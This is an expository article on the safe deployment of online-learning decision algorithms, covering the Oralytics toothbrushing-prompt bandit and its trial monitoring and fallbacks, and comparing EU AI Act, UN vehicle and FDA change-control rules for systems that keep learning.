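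The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which predicts the reward of each action in the current situation without estimating the value of the next state. The reward is the participant's brushing score in seconds, minus a penalty when a prompt is likely to make later ones less effective. The estimated advantage of sending a prompt is f(s) · β. Here f(s) contains the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts, whether the participant opened the app the day before, and a constant. The weights β are uncertain, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over them and sends a prompt with probability

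π(s) = average of ρ(f(s) · β) over that distribution

The function ρ rises smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8 as the advantage increases.

This design avoids several problems of deep Q-learning:

- The algorithm has no bootstrapped targets.
- It fits a linear model to all the data so far, without small training batches or a replay buffer that discards old data.
- A small change in the estimates changes the probability of a prompt only slightly.
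- It keeps trying both actions. Over 140 decisions, each participant should receive at least 28 prompts on average and go without at least 28 times.

The drawback is that the algorithm sends a prompt at least one time in five, even when it estimates that the prompt is almost certainly useless. This is tolerable for a phone notification, but a car could not try a dangerous lane change one time in five.

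### Monitoring and fallback rules

Even a stable algorithm can fail if the software around it breaks. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) sort such problems by severity. Red problems threaten participants' experience or the usefulness of the data, yellow ones impair learning or personalisation, and green ones need documentation for later analysis. Oralytics had three fallback rules, which the team set before the trial:

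- Each morning, the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the full 70 days ahead. If a phone couldn't fetch the new schedule, it followed the last one it had received.
- If the system couldn't build a schedule, it chose each prompt with probability 0.5.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored what it had but did not learn from it.

The trial needed all three safeguards. The learning service went down twice, affecting 23 participants the first time and 24 the second, but their phones continued with saved schedules. In another incident, the central software sent blank schedules to some participants, and the team fixed the problem the next business day. Despite the safeguards, an engineering fault made the data from seven participants unusable.

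The same study covers MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app designed to reduce cannabis use among young adults. On the trial's first day, staff removed fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm, so some people received decisions meant for others. The team fixed this within a day. When a crash later interrupted an update, the system kept using its previous decision rule until the next day's update succeeded.

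These safeguards are much better at catching broken software than bad policies. The study's preprint, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), lists the Oralytics alerts. Two check whether a participant received a prompt at none or all of a week's 14 decision points. Others check for failed data transfers and updates. None compares brushing under the new decision rule with brushing under the old one. A correctly working algorithm that sent a prompt with probability 0.2 at each decision point would trigger the no-prompt alert in 4.4% of weeks, while a bad policy that sent useless prompts half the time would almost never trigger either prompt-count alert.

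### Apparent learning can be noise

Trella and colleagues also examined whether Oralytics had learned anything real. They built a simulation from the 72 participants with usable data. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, then compared the estimates with those from the real trial.

In some situations, the learning appeared genuine. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when a participant had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They seemed ineffective in the morning when a participant had brushed well, had received more prompts and had used the app.

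In another situation, the estimated benefit of a prompt rose during the trial, but the simulations in which prompts had no benefit produced much the same pattern, so anyone who looked only at the estimate could have mistaken chance for learning. Every participant also received the learning algorithm, so the trial cannot show whether Oralytics worked better than a fixed rule.

Checking an online learner's decisions afterwards requires a complete record of the data it had at each one. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that the Oralytics and MiWaves teams rebuilt the model's parameters for each update from stored data and matched them to the logs. In one deployment of HeartSteps, an earlier program that suggested physical activity, the algorithm used estimates when step counts arrived late. The real counts later overwrote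 those estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend specifying the update rule before a trial and avoiding manual changes during the trial. They distinguish parameter updates from code changes, which need a new version number. During MiWaves, for example, developers corrected a bug that had given the algorithm the wrong time of day, and recorded which decisions came from the corrected version.

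### When a fixed policy becomes outdated

Conditions can still change after a policy is frozen. Oralytics itself had this problem because it timed its prompts from a fixed schedule. Before the trial, participants gave their usual morning and evening brushing times for weekdays and weekends, and the system used those answers throughout. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) uses the trial's data to show that such fixed times can stop matching when people actually brush, and compares them with times that adapt to each person's behavior.

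The same problem can affect a treatment policy when the patient population changes, or a driving policy when roadworks alter a junction. Ghosh and colleagues list changes in population, technology and environment among the reasons a model that worked in one deployment may fail in the next. After such a change, keeping an old version because it passed its tests can be more dangerous than replacing it.

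Learning separately for each user is not always the fastest way to adapt. An app can learn a user's brushing times from a few weeks of their own data, but the effect of a prompt is harder to measure. In simulations based on the Oralytics trial, one model shared by all participants achieved an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, slightly higher than the 69.4 seconds for separate models.

Pooling matters much more for rare crashes. Suppose ice again raises the crash rate from one in 10,000 lane changes to one in 1,000. A car that makes 20 lane changes a day would have its first crash after 50 days on average. A fleet of 10,000 such cars would have about 200 crashes on the first icy day, compared with 20 on a summer day. Engineers could recognise the danger from the first few hours of fleet data and tell every car to stop changing lanes on ice, without waiting to train a new policy. With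 periodic release, policies mainly adapt less to individual users and local conditions, and the system responds slowly to changes that need a new policy instead of a simple restriction.

### European rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The article does not require each new policy to be at least as good as the previous one.

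Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them for the initial assessment. A provider could specify the update rule of Oralytics and the range of its probabilities. A provider could also specify the training procedure of a deep Q-network, but would find it much harder to determine the resulting changes in performance. A recital of the Act adds that monitoring after release is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

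These duties do not apply directly to type-approved cars. Under Article 2(2), as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain sectoral laws, including vehicle type approval, and Articles 15 and 43 are not among them. The 2024 Act instead requires the European Commission to take the technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15 but not Article 43, into account when it makes new rules under vehicle law.

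The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems, such as AI used in employment or critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

### Vehicle software and automated driving

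Vehicle manufacturers in countries that apply UN Regulation 156 must have a certified system for managing software updates. They have to record software versions, check whether an update affects an approved function and, where necessary, have the approval extended. If a wireless update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This does not protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. A car that changed its own parameters every minute would have no fixed version to record, so direct learning would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

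The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a new regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), its two main requirements are that manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The forum did not plan to amend Regulation 156 at its June session, and that regulation is absent from the Council of the EU's list of proposed changes.

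According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the regulation is number 185 and covers vehicles including passenger and goods vehicles. Countries have six months to object after formal notification, so it can't take effect before late December 2026. A parallel proposal for a Global Technical Regulation requires virtual, track and road tests, plus monitoring and reporting after deployment (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A safety case that relies on tests of one version would need new evidence wherever the next version might behave differently.

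### Approving medical changes in advance

US medical regulators let manufacturers seek approval for some future changes along with the original device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the necessary document a predetermined change control plan. It issued final guidance in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the December version recommends that a plan contain three parts:

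- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some modifications still require a new submission. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

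A plan for a value-based treatment policy could specify when to retrain it, which data to use and which tests the new version must pass, even if nobody could predict which recommendations would change. The manufacturer would still need to test each important group of patients separately. If 50 treatments in a group all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.
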